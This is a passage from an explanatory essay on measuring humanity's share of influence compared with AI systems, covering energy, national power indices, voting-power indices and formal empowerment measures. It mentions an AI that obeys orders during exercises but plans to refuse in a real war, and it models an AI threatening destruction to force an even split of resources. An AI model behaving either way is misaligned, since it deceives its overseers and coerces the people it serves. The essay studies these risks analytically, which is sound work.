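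If the matter is at 300 K and the sky at 3 K, the second bracket is about 94. If the civilisation waits until the sky is at 0.3 K, the bracket is about 992, so it can erase more than ten times as many bits. A civilisation that cools its matter to 3 K straight away, and then exploits each tiny further drop in the sky's temperature as it happens, gains almost nothing beyond the first 94. The gain from each small drop is proportional to the square of its size, so many tiny drops add up to far less than one large one.

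Even this stage might be a long way off. A civilisation could trap some of the sky's radiation in a large container and use it as another cold store, and it could repeat this as long as it had matter to build with. Matter with no free energy of its own would therefore still be valuable, but measuring humanity's share of free energy would not count it.

The reply is convincing about the present universe, which is very far from equilibrium. Bennett and colleagues are less sure about the distant future, because their model leaves out features of an expanding universe that might undermine both sides' conclusions. But both sides treat the supply of free energy as limited and disagree only about when to use it.

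Equal shares of negentropy could still produce unequal amounts of thinking, because the negentropy a computer uses per step depends on its speed. Bennett and colleagues point out that in the most realistic physical models of computing, running each step faster wastes more negentropy through a kind of friction, while running it slower leaves more time for errors. The most efficient speed is somewhere in between. If friction is inversely proportional to the time per step and errors are proportional to it, a computer running ten times faster than the most efficient speed uses about five times as much negentropy on each step. A party forced to hurry by a race would get much less thinking from its share than one that could take its time.

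### Counting matter

A party's share of matter depends heavily on which kinds of matter count. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that in a region the size of a supercluster (a large group of galaxy clusters), about 85% of the mass is dark matter, whose composition is unknown, and 14% is thin gas between the galaxies. Stars make up 0.8% and planets about 0.001%. A party that owned every star and planet there would have less than 1% of the mass, or about 5% if dark matter did not count.

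How useful a kilogram is also depends on technology. A typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into radiation over its lifetime. Someone who could convert all of a star's mass into energy, perhaps using a black hole, would get more than a thousand times as much energy from it as someone who could only collect its light. Kilograms therefore suit the symmetry argument only if everyone has similar technology.

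### When joules track influence

Plants and algae store roughly 130 TW of the sunlight they absorb, about seven times what civilisation uses. They do not have seven times its influence, because a forest cannot decide to use its energy for something else. A farmer can replace a wheat field with solar panels, so the field's energy plausibly counts as the farmer's. Measuring influence by energy share therefore requires something like the command test.

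The influence of nuclear weapons is harder to measure by energy. A president's body uses about 6,000 joules in a minute spent ordering a launch. Counting the energy in the weapons as the president's own would still understate the launch's effect. A one-megaton warhead releases about 4.2 × 10^15 joules, which civilisation uses in less than four minutes. A thousand of them hold as much energy as civilisation uses in two and a half days, but exploding them over a thousand cities would affect the future far more than two and a half days of ordinary driving, heating and manufacturing.

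Control of energy gave some countries power in 1973. Oil then supplied 46% of the world's energy, and the members of OPEC, an organisation of oil-exporting countries, produced half of that oil, according to the Energy Institute. With about 23% of the world's energy, they could impose an embargo on the United States, Japan and other large consumers and set their own prices, because their customers could not quickly replace the oil. After a second shock in 1979, oil cost ten times as much as at the start of the decade, even after adjusting for inflation. Customers eventually found other sources of energy, and oil consumption never returned to its earlier growth of 7.8% a year.

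A party can also control energy that it does not own. In early 2026, fighting in the Middle East effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. Persian Gulf exporters still had their reserves, but much of their oil and gas could no longer reach buyers.

A group's share of energy is most likely to reflect its influence when energy is the resource everyone is short of and everyone can use it equally well. Both conditions might hold in the distant future. But a severe shortage would also make energy worth fighting over, as Salib and Goldstein concede, so humanity's share of free energy would measure its influence only if people could defend that share.

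## Political and military power as the measure

People defend what they own through governments, courts and armies, so one could measure influence by who controls those institutions instead of by wealth, chips or energy. Control can mean *formal authority*, which is the legal right to decide, such as a vote, a public office or the command of an army. It can also mean *actual power*, which is the ability to change what happens, with or without that legal right.

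Legal power can differ greatly from actual influence. A British monarch may legally refuse any bill that Parliament passes, but none has done so since 1708, and in practice the monarch has almost no say in Britain's laws.

### Why formal authority stays at 100%

Humans cast every vote and hold practically every public office and military command. Albania came closest to an exception in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, but the president's decree made Rama responsible for the system. Humanity's share of formal authority is therefore 100% or negligibly less.

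Humans' legal share of political power would still be 100% if every minister in the world signed whatever an AI adviser had drafted. Like the share of legally owned property, it can fall only when the law changes, so it would not reflect a gradual loss of power. When the law does change, the share might fall very suddenly. If a country gave each AI a vote, a company could create a majority of the electorate in an afternoon by copying one AI. Voting power indices, which measure how often a vote would change the result, improve on a plain count of votes but are also based on the legal rules.

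### How scholars count the power of states

Scholars of international relations face a similar problem, since states are equal in law but very unequal in power. They usually measure power by counting resources. The most widely used measure is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* gives CINC scores for 1816 to 2022.

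To calculate a state's score, one divides its amount of each component by the world total for that year, which gives six shares, and takes their average:

CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) gives the example of a state with shares of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 3% and 7.6%, which scores 0.031, or 3.1% of the world's capabilities. All the scores add up to about 1, so CINC at least has the right form for measuring humanity's share. But a single component can greatly change a state's score. An early version of the data listed Russia with 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about 1 million, and that typing error alone raised Russia's score from 0.05 to 0.11.

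The project's manual defines power as the ability to exercise and resist influence, and distinguishes it from material capabilities. CINC leaves out geography, because the value of being an island depends on the opponent. It also leaves out the quality of a country's institutions, which affects how well the country uses its capabilities. Political scientist Jennifer Lind (2024) points out some odd results. By CINC, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in the 1970s, just as the Soviets were falling behind in technology, and India was the world's third-greatest power in 2007, far ahead of France, Germany and Britain.

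More elaborate formulas have not helped much. The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) describes a study by the research institute RAND, which found that complex indexes almost always ranked countries in the same order as a single figure such as gross domestic product, military spending or energy consumption.

### Beckley's alternative

In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that GDP and CINC are flawed because they are gross measures, which count what a country produces but don't deduct what it spends on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. A poor country with a huge population can have a large economy but little left over to influence others. Beckley adjusts for this by multiplying GDP by GDP per capita. If two countries have equal GDPs but one has four times as many people, the more populous country gets a quarter of the other's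 score.

He uses the example of nineteenth-century China, which lost the Opium Wars of 1839–42 and 1856–60 to Britain. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that China's economy was about six times the size of Britain's in 1820 and still nearly twice the size in 1870. On Beckley's measure, China was ahead by about two to one in 1820, but Britain was ahead by about three to one in 1870, when the average Briton produced six times as much as the average Chinese person. The measure therefore explains the second defeat better than the first.

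Beckley also tested the measures on disputes and wars involving great powers over the past 200 years. His measure predicted the outcomes more accurately than gross indicators. When he replaced gross indicators with his measure in recent studies from leading journals, most of the statistical models fitted their data better. However, resources of any kind are an uncertain guide to who wins. The American Interest cites Ivan Arreguín-Toft's study of 196 wars as evidence that the standard measures cannot reliably predict victory.

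In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of Beckley's book on the same subject, Emma Ashford objects that his formula omits human capital and the security costs he says matter. Joshua Shifrinson points out that the Soviet Union competed with the United States for decades, even though its economy was inefficient and never more than about 40% of the size of America's. He argues that a measure of power therefore needs a threshold above which a state counts as a serious rival.

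Lind later estimated one by comparing each of the states that scholars generally regard as the great powers of 1820 to 1990 with the leading state of its time.

| Measure | Median great power, as a share of the leading state | Middle half of great powers |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 27% | 17–45% |
| GDP × GDP per capita | 15% | 8–28% |
| Military spending | 48% | 23–105% |

All three measures separated the great powers from other countries fairly well, but GDP per capita alone did not. Beckley concludes from his measure that China lags far behind the United States. On Lind's updated figures, China has 36% of America's score, more than twice what the typical great power had.

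Her results suggest that a party's influence does not rise in proportion to its resources. If AIs had 15% as much as humans on Beckley's measure, humans would have 87% of the combined total, but AIs could still be a serious rival, because the typical great power was no stronger than that relative to the leading state. Resources alone don't make a rival, though. Japan in 1980 scored 32% of America's level on Beckley's measure but had only 6% of its military spending, because it chose not to build large forces.

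### What states have needed people for

A country gets the same score on these measures whether its citizens, a dictator or an AI system directs it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that citizens' influence over their states has always rested on more than votes, because states have needed people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and work as officials. A government that treated them badly enough risked a revolt or a coup. Soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials could apply a harsh law leniently. States also needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies.

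AI could remove all of these reasons to keep citizens content. If machines produce most of the income, the state can fund itself by taxing AI profits. Automated police and soldiers could be built without sympathy for protesters, and better surveillance may let a government stop a protest before it begins. Politicians would still win elections, but they might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Governments that refused to automate could fall behind foreign rivals that did. Voting would continue, but voters would have fewer and fewer ways to punish a government that ignored them.

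*Rentier states*, which live on oil revenue or other outside income instead of taxes, offer a partial precedent. Kulveit and colleagues describe them as less dependent on their citizens and able to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. They also point out that if the state shared out the wealth AI creates, people's incomes would be protected, but people would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them. Such a policy could therefore keep humanity's share of income steady while weakening its political power.

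There is a good case that votes can work even when a government doesn't depend on its citizens' work or military service. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), tracked countries from before they relied on oil and minerals and found that this reliance did not promote dictatorship in the long run. Democratic institutions may therefore outlast the conditions that produced them. AI officials who reliably followed the law might even carry out voters' decisions more faithfully than human officials do.

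But oil money replaces only taxes. Norway still has human soldiers, judges and police, and any government that wanted to abolish pensions or elections would need people like them to enforce the decision. No state has ever governed without human soldiers and officials, so we can't learn from the examples of pensioners and oil producers what would happen to voters in a state without them.

Citizens can also lose power without reducing humanity's share. If a president had an automated army that obeyed every order, other people would lose power to the president, but humanity's share under the command test would remain 100%. It would fall only if humans could no longer redirect the army. Under the values test, it might fall earlier, depending on whether "what people want" means what the president wants or what everybody wants.

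### Dividing the counts between humans and AIs

Suppose AIs run all armies, ministries and industry, and no human can overrule them. One could treat humans and AIs as two states and calculate a CINC score for each.

| Component | What the division depends on | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | whether AI copies count as people | 100% if they don't |
| Urban population | whether AI copies count as people | 100% if they don't |
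| Military personnel | whether AI-run weapons count as troops | 100% if they don't, near 0% if they do |
| Military spending | who can redirect the money | 0% |
| Energy consumption | who can redirect the energy | 0% |
| Iron and steel production | who can redirect the steel | 0% |

If neither AI copies nor AI-run weapons count, humans score 50%, although they control nothing important. The Correlates of War Project defines military personnel as troops whom a national government commands and holds ready for combat against foreign enemies. If only people count as troops, a single remaining human regiment would make up 100% of the world's military personnel. If the weapons do count, humans still score 33% from their total and urban populations alone.

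CINC also has no component for chips or software. The project chose indicators that would mean roughly the same thing from 1816 onwards, which allows comparisons between distant years but leaves out new sources of power. In the roundtable on Beckley's book, Mauro Gilli warned that a technological revolution could make today's sources of wealth and power obsolete. Adding compute as a seventh component would not solve the problem. If AIs took control of every chip in the world and nothing else changed, the human score would fall only from 100% to 86%, because each component would count for one seventh of the score.

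Beckley's measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per capita, is even harder to divide between humans and AIs because it requires a headcount. Suppose people produce $100 trillion a year and AIs produce $10 trillion. With 8.2 billion people and a million AI copies, humans have 1.2% of the combined score. If a billion smaller copies did exactly the same work, humans would have 92%. The measure also doesn't account for who controls a country's output. If AIs quadrupled that output and the population stayed the same, the country's score would rise sixteenfold, even if its citizens had lost all control over how to use the output.

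Beckley's underlying idea is to subtract what a party spends on maintaining itself, which does not require a headcount. Suppose that people produce $100 trillion and need $80 trillion of it to feed, house and protect themselves, while the AIs produce $10 trillion and spend $2 trillion of it on electricity and replacement chips. Humans then have $20 trillion left over and the AIs have $8 trillion, so humans hold 71% of the surplus, compared with 91% of total output. But this measure depends on which human spending counts as upkeep. A holiday, for example, might be a necessity or a free choice, and the more human spending is counted as upkeep, the smaller humanity's share becomes.

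Humanity's share of military power depends on whose orders the weapons would follow. Generals can test this in exercises by giving unexpected orders, changing targets or telling an AI system to stand down. These tests would expose a system that could not follow such orders, but an AI with its own goals would have good reason to obey in an exercise and wait for a real war to refuse.

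## Influence as making a difference to outcomes

*Counterfactual control* is the degree to which outcomes would have been different had a party chosen differently. Generals test for it when they give an AI system an unexpected order to see whether it obeys. A party can hold resources without any such control. For example, someone who has lost the only key to a billion dollars in bitcoin still owns the money but can't affect anything with it.

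The classic definition comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. If a man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right, they will do as he says, but he has no power over them because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who makes the traffic turn at a junction does have power over it. Dahl measures the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

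M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a polite request from his professor leaves it at 1%. M is then zero. If the professor threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99%, M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father's request to mow the lawn makes his son less likely to do it because he always goes swimming when asked.

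Dahl calls resources the base of power, which is "inert, passive" until somebody uses it. For example, a professor's base is the right to fail students, and it affects what they read only through the threat of failing them. Shares of wealth, chips or energy therefore measure influence only if parties with more resources reliably get larger responses from others.

Measuring responses directly makes different kinds of influence hard to compare. Dahl could almost certainly get ten students to turn up for a Friday afternoon exam, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from staying longer than the law allowed. He saw no way to say who had more power without making an arbitrary choice, because no single scale combines the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability. Without such a scale, influence cannot be added up into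 a total, so humanity's share of it cannot be calculated.

Dahl also restricts power to relations between people, but much of the long-run future concerns things like stars and planets. William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) fits better because it treats power more broadly, as the ability to restrict outcomes. On this view, anyone whose actions cannot narrow the range of outcomes has no control over the future.

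### Votes and voting power

Voting avoids the problem of scale because a motion can only pass or fail. Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51. *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie, 2011) uses this well-known example to compare two measures of power.

The *Banzhaf index* counts swings. A voter has a swing in a winning group if the group would lose without that voter. Three groups can win: the 50 with the 49, the 50 with the 1, and all three together. The largest shareholder has a swing in all three groups. Each of the others has a swing only when paired with the largest, because a group of all three would still win if one of the smaller two left. That makes five swings, so the Banzhaf shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

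To calculate the *Shapley–Shubik index*, we suppose that the shareholders join the yes side one at a time. The pivotal shareholder is the one whose votes bring the total to 51 or more.

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | 50, 99, 100 | the one with 49 |
| 50, 1, 49 | 50, 51, 100 | the one with 1 |
| 49, 50, 1 | 49, 99, 100 | the one with 50 |
| 49, 1, 50 | 49, 50, 100 | the one with 50 |
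| 1, 50, 49 | 1, 51, 100 | the one with 50 |
| 1, 49, 50 | 1, 50, 100 | the one with 50 |

The largest shareholder is pivotal in four of the six orders and the others in one each, so their shares of power are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. On both indices, the shareholder with 49% of the votes has the same power as the one with 1%, because each can win only with the largest shareholder's help. If one vote moves from the largest shareholder to the smallest, the votes are 49, 49 and 2. Any two shareholders can then win, so all three have equal power, as *Voting power* shows.

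The indices roughly agree in this example, but *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* reports large differences between them when there are very many small voters. Suppose an AI had 1% of the votes in a world election, 8.2 billion people shared the other 99%, and a simple majority won. If people always voted as a bloc, the AI would have no power on either index. If they voted separately, the Shapley–Shubik index would give the AI about 1%, because the AI would be pivotal only if it joined when the yes side already had between 49% and 50% of the votes.

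The Banzhaf index would give the AI almost 100%, because it treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each person tossed a coin. Billions of coin tosses split almost exactly evenly, so the AI would decide nearly every election. Real voters respond to the same events and arguments, so most elections would not be nearly that close, though the AI would still decide any that were.

### Getting what one wants without affecting anything

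The philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1980 that a person's success has two parts, luck and decisiveness. Luck is how often people would get what they want if they did nothing. Decisiveness is how much more often they get it because of what they do. The political scientist Keith Dowding later added that luck can be systematic, since the way a society works may regularly favour a group that exerts no power.

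Suppose the shareholders with 50, 49 and 1 votes each vote yes half the time, independently of one another. The largest shareholder gets the result they voted for on 7/8 of the motions, and the other two on 5/8. A bystander who has no votes but always agrees with the largest shareholder also gets the result they want on 7/8 of the motions. The bystander is more successful than the shareholder with 49 votes, but has no effect on the outcomes.

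In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page tried to separate influence from coincidence in the United States. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each change, they estimated support at the 50th percentile of income, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th, to represent the economic elite. They also compared how many powerful interest groups were for and against it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

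| Whose preferences | Coefficient when considered alone | Coefficient when all three are considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The coefficients measure how strongly support for a policy predicts its adoption. Average citizens seem influential when considered alone, but not once the model accounts for what the elite and interest groups want. If one in five affluent people favoured a change, it had about an 18% chance of adoption, and if four in five did, about 45%. If that difference were causal, it would be an M of 0.27 on Dahl's measure. The chance stayed near 30% however many average citizens favoured the change. Gilens and Page conclude that average citizens often get what they want, but only through "democracy by coincidence", because they often agree with the elite.

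This agreement also makes the finding hard to establish. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of the two income groups were on the same side on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies, or 89.6%. On the other 185, the rich won only slightly more often than the middle, 98 times to 87.

However, counting wins measures success rather than power. The rich favoured the change in 107 of the 185 disputes, which put them at a disadvantage because most proposed changes fail. If every disputed proposal had had the same 32% chance of adoption, whoever favoured it, the rich would have won about 87 times and the middle about 98. The rich therefore did better than the near-even count suggests. Changes that only the rich favoured passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for changes that only the middle favoured.

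Bashir (2015) found that swapping the coefficients for average citizens and elites barely affects how many policy changes the model predicts correctly. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) tested an earlier method of Gilens's, which used only policies on which income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. When Enns applied it to artificial data in which poor and affluent people had equal influence, the method still gave the poor a coefficient of about zero and the affluent 0.49, close to the results from real data of 0.02 and 0.46.

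Correcting this fault introduced the opposite one, making both groups appear to have influence when only one did in the artificial data. Enns also found that the results of the method in Gilens and Page's 2014 article depend heavily on an uncertain estimate of survey error. He concludes that the data cannot show which income group the government responds to, although policy does follow the opinion of the public as a whole.

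The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), who discussed the article with Enns on his blog, doubts that Enns's results change the political conclusions much, because influence probably rises a great deal between the 90th percentile of income and the top. Enns agrees that the surveys provide no information about the super-rich. The 90th percentile was a household income of only about $146,000 in 2012 dollars.

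### Wishes met by an AI that nobody can overrule

The same difficulty would arise if AIs ran the economy and the government, and people were happy with the results. The more often people and AIs wanted the same thing, the harder it would be to tell from past decisions which of them was in control.

Suppose people cannot overrule the AIs but get nearly everything they want, including new cities. The AIs might be following people's wishes, in which case they would plant forests if people came to prefer forests. Or they might have a fixed goal of building cities, which happens to suit people. People would be equally satisfied either way until they changed their minds, but they would have counterfactual control only if the AIs were following their wishes.

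| What the AI does | Would a different order change the outcome? | Would a different wish change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys orders | yes | only if people give an order |
| Follows wishes but cannot be overruled | no | yes |
| Pursues fixed goals that suit people | no | no |
| Shapes people's wishes, then obeys their orders | yes | only if people give an order |

If people are content with the outcome, the values test based on present wishes counts the AI's resources as human in all four cases. The command test counts them as human only if the AI obeys orders. Neither test distinguishes an AI that follows wishes from one whose fixed goals happen to match them. This difference determines whether people have flexible influence, because they can't decide later what to use their influence for if their decision would change nothing.

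An AI that shapes people's wishes and then obeys them passes both tests, so to see who is in control, one has to look at where those wishes came from. Dahl describes a company president whose officials carry out every new policy as soon as he announces it. He seems to run the company until an investigation finds that the head of sales had suggested each policy to him beforehand. To measure the president's control, one would have to ask what he would have ordered without those suggestions.

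Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes several kinds of power that people could lose. Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a good life, and disenfranchisement means losing influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. By these definitions, people could live well and still be completely disenfranchised if their AI had fixed goals that suited them. If the AI instead followed their wishes, they would keep some influence over civilisation.

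People might still be subject to domination, which Bales defines as illegitimate power over others. On one view, an AI that could control people against their interests dominates them even if it never does so. Not all power over people is illegitimate, though. A basketball coach who decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit, does not disempower them.

### Why control does not add up to a share

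If an AI follows people's wishes but could stop, the outcome depends on both the people and the AI. It would have been different if the people had wished for something else, or if the AI had ignored them. By this measure, each has 100% of the control, so the total is 200%.

The total can also be zero. Suppose all three members of a committee vote yes. If the rules require unanimity, each member could have blocked the motion, so each has 100% of the control and the total is 300%. If the rules require only a majority, no member could have changed the result alone, so the total is zero, even though the committee made the decision. Dividing each member's control by the total gives each a one-third share under the unanimity rule, but the shares are undefined under majority rule because both numbers are zero.

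The Banzhaf index avoids the zero by averaging over all possible votes. Under majority rule, each member is decisive for half of the ways the other two could vote, and under unanimity for a quarter of them. The three members' chances of being decisive add up to 1.5 under majority rule and 0.75 under unanimity. Dividing each member's chance by the total gives a share of one third in both cases, even though the chance itself is half as large under unanimity. Similarly, humanity's share of control could stay constant while people's control fell, as long as all other control fell in the same proportion.

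Shapley values, which divided the credit between the AI and its electricity suppliers by averaging each party's contribution over every order of joining, add up to the full total without rescaling. In any one order, a party's contribution is what it adds to what the earlier parties achieved, so the contributions sum to what all the parties achieve together. The average over all orders therefore has the same total. In a vote, exactly one voter in each order turns a losing group into a winning one, so the Shapley–Shubik shares sum to one.

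The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, parties that contribute equally must get equal shares, and a party that never adds anything must get nothing. If the parties play two separate games, each party's share in the combined game must be the sum of its shares in the two games.

The rule gives every order of joining the same weight, although some alliances are far more likely than others. It also needs a single number for what each group could achieve. This number is easy to find for a vote, but finding one for the long-run future raises Dahl's problem of a common scale again.

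The result also depends on who counts as a separate party. If humanity and an AI must both agree to every decision, each gets 50%. If nine countries and the AI all have vetoes, each gets 10%, so humans get 90% in total. Dividing people into nine parties raises their share here because each party has its own veto. It lowered their share in the electricity example because any one supplier could replace the others.

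### A threat from a party with 1%

Measuring a group's influence this way also requires an assumption about how parties outside the group would act. For example, what humans could achieve without an AI's agreement depends on whether the AI would leave humans alone or attack them. This assumption can matter more than almost any difference in resources, as in Christiano's case of a minority with 1% of the resources that threatens to destroy everything unless it gets an even split.

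Suppose humans have 99 units of resources and an AI has 1. If they would leave each other alone after failing to reach a deal, the Shapley value gives humans 99 and the AI 1. But if the AI would certainly destroy everything without a deal, neither side would keep anything, so each gets 50, and the AI's influence is fifty times its share of resources.

The threat can work even if it might fail. Suppose that without a deal, the AI attempts destruction and succeeds with probability q. Humans can then expect 99(1 − q) without a deal and the AI can expect 1 − q. The Shapley value gives the AI the average of what it could expect alone and what its agreement adds to the humans' holdings:

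½[(1 − q) + (100 − 99(1 − q))] = 1 + 49q

Even a 10% chance of success would give the AI almost 6% of the total. Each percentage point that people take off that chance is worth about half a percent of everything to them.

The AI would lose everything it had if it carried out the threat, so people might not believe it. If they did believe it, the AI could gain influence without destroying anything, like a professor who never has to fail the student. Taylor's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the payoffs always add up to 1, and destruction would reduce them to zero.

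In principle, humans could copy the AI's threat. If 99 human groups each had 1% of the resources and could just as credibly threaten to destroy everything, all 100 parties would have equal power, and the AI's share would fall back to 1%. But a human group would have more trouble making the threat believable. If the AI placed no value on what people did with their resources, it would lose only its own 1% by carrying out the threat. A human group would also be destroying the 98% that other people held, much of which they might have used for things the group valued.

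## Formal and empirical measures of human control

Voting indices apply only to decisions with a fixed list of voters and two possible results. AI researchers have developed more general measures of control, which score a person's situation by what the person could bring about from there. The researchers model the world as a set of possible states, and each action changes the chances of reaching different states.

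### Empowerment

The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed the oldest of these measures, *empowerment*, in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel. A person sends a signal by acting, and anyone who looks at the resulting state receives it. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information about the person's actions that the resulting state could carry:

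E = max I(A; S′)

A is the action, S′ is the later state, and I is their mutual information, the average number of bits that seeing the state reveals about the action. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing actions.

If a person's actions change nothing, E is zero. If the person can reliably produce any of eight states, E is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. As Salge, Glackin and Polani point out in *Empowerment* (2013), only potential influence counts, so people keep their empowerment even while they do nothing. Empowerment resembles flexible influence in this respect.

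However, E can be high even if nobody cares about the differences between the states. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and an AI that decides which controls work. Suppose the AI connects seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals. At each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or none, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. If the AI instead disconnects the switches and lets the person reach any one of the four goals, at any of the three steps or not at all, there are 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An AI that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore connect the useless switches.

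Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether people know what their actions will do. A reliable light switch gives its owner 1 bit of empowerment. If the switch does the opposite of its label on a random 10% of presses, it gives 0.53 bits. A switch that always does the opposite also gives 1 bit, even if its owner never works this out. The blog post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives a more extreme example, in which an AI hands you a remote control to the universe without telling you what the buttons do.

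What a person can change also depends on what others do. An AI that immediately undid everything a person did would reduce that person's empowerment to zero. The standard formula measures the empowerment of a single agent, and according to *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), it does not extend directly to several interacting agents. It therefore provides no total to divide between humans and AIs.

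### Averaging over possible goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), introduced a measure that takes goals into account. They call it POWER, in capitals, and it is the average of how well an agent could do across many possible goals. A goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent could collect from state s onwards, if each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is less than 1. Then

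POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to a second state will choose the better one, and the higher of two random numbers averages 2/3. With n states to choose from, POWER is n/(n + 1).

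A person with no choices therefore has a POWER of 0.5, while an AI with thousands of options has almost 1. The person would have about a third of their combined POWER. In Brian Barry's terms, POWER counts luck as well as decisiveness.

POWER also depends on which goals are averaged and their weights. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that if the only goal were to be in the dead end, the dead end would have the highest POWER. They respond by considering every way of swapping the rewards among the states. If one state offers a copy of all the options another state offers, then the first state has the higher POWER under at least as many of these swaps as the second does.

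Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we learn little about the goals anybody has by counting swapped goals. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have valued them the other way round. He also imagines "Dreamland", a large network that an agent can never leave, made up of trivial states such as counting sheep. With enough of these states, Dreamland scores higher than places with real alternatives.

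Thorstad is criticizing the prediction that AIs will seek power, but his objection also applies to measuring human power. With random rewards, a prisoner who can choose among 1,000 puzzles has a POWER of 0.999, while a free person who can choose among 100 careers has a POWER of 0.990.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that without information about an agent's final goals, we cannot always rank its options by how much power they give. The ranking is more informative when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. We may therefore be able to recognise a complete loss of human control without being able to say whether people have 60% or 40% of the control.

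### Counting the goals people can reach

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures how reliably a person could reach each of many goals. A goal is a set of states the person might want the world to be in. The person's capability C for a goal is 1 if the world is already in one of those states and 0 if the person has no chance of getting there. Otherwise, C is its expected value one step later, multiplied by a discount factor γ. C is therefore the probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, discounted for delay. If γ is 0.99, a goal the person is certain to reach in ten steps has a C of about 0.90.

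Individual power I combines these capabilities:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals on the list, and ζ (zeta) controls how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from requirements they think any measure of power should meet.

| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
| It doesn't matter which goal has which C; raising any C raises power smoothly; a goal with the same C in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher; adding an unreachable goal changes nothing | power depends on a sum of some function f(C) over the goals |
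| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | f curves upwards |
| Delaying all goals equally never changes which situation ranks higher | f(C) is proportional to C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| A person's powers in two unrelated settings add up | power is proportional to the logarithm of the sum |

The logarithm is necessary because the numbers of options for separate goals multiply. Someone who can choose any of eight results at work and any of four at home can choose among 32 combinations, and log₂ 32 is 5 bits, the sum of 3 bits for work and 2 bits for home.

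Eight goals that a person is certain to reach give log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If C is only 0.5 for each and ζ is 2, the value Heitzig and Potham suggest, each goal contributes 0.25. The sum is then 2 and the person has 1 bit, the same as someone with two certain goals. (This leaves out any goal that the present state already meets. Heitzig and Potham include at least one such goal, so that power never falls below zero.)

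The capabilities come from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, so unlabelled buttons give little power. Extra options can even reduce a person's power. Suppose someone is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any given other option, and ζ is 2. Their power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options and falls to 1.5 bits with 100, because they often pick the wrong one. Their empowerment would keep rising over the same range, from 4.2 to 6.6 bits.

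The score still depends on how finely one divides the goals. If "own a house" becomes "own a red house" and "own a blue house", a person who could own either one gains a goal even though nothing in the world has changed. Comparisons between people, or between people and AIs, therefore require the same list of goals for all of them.

To combine many people's power into one figure, Heitzig and Potham use

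P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

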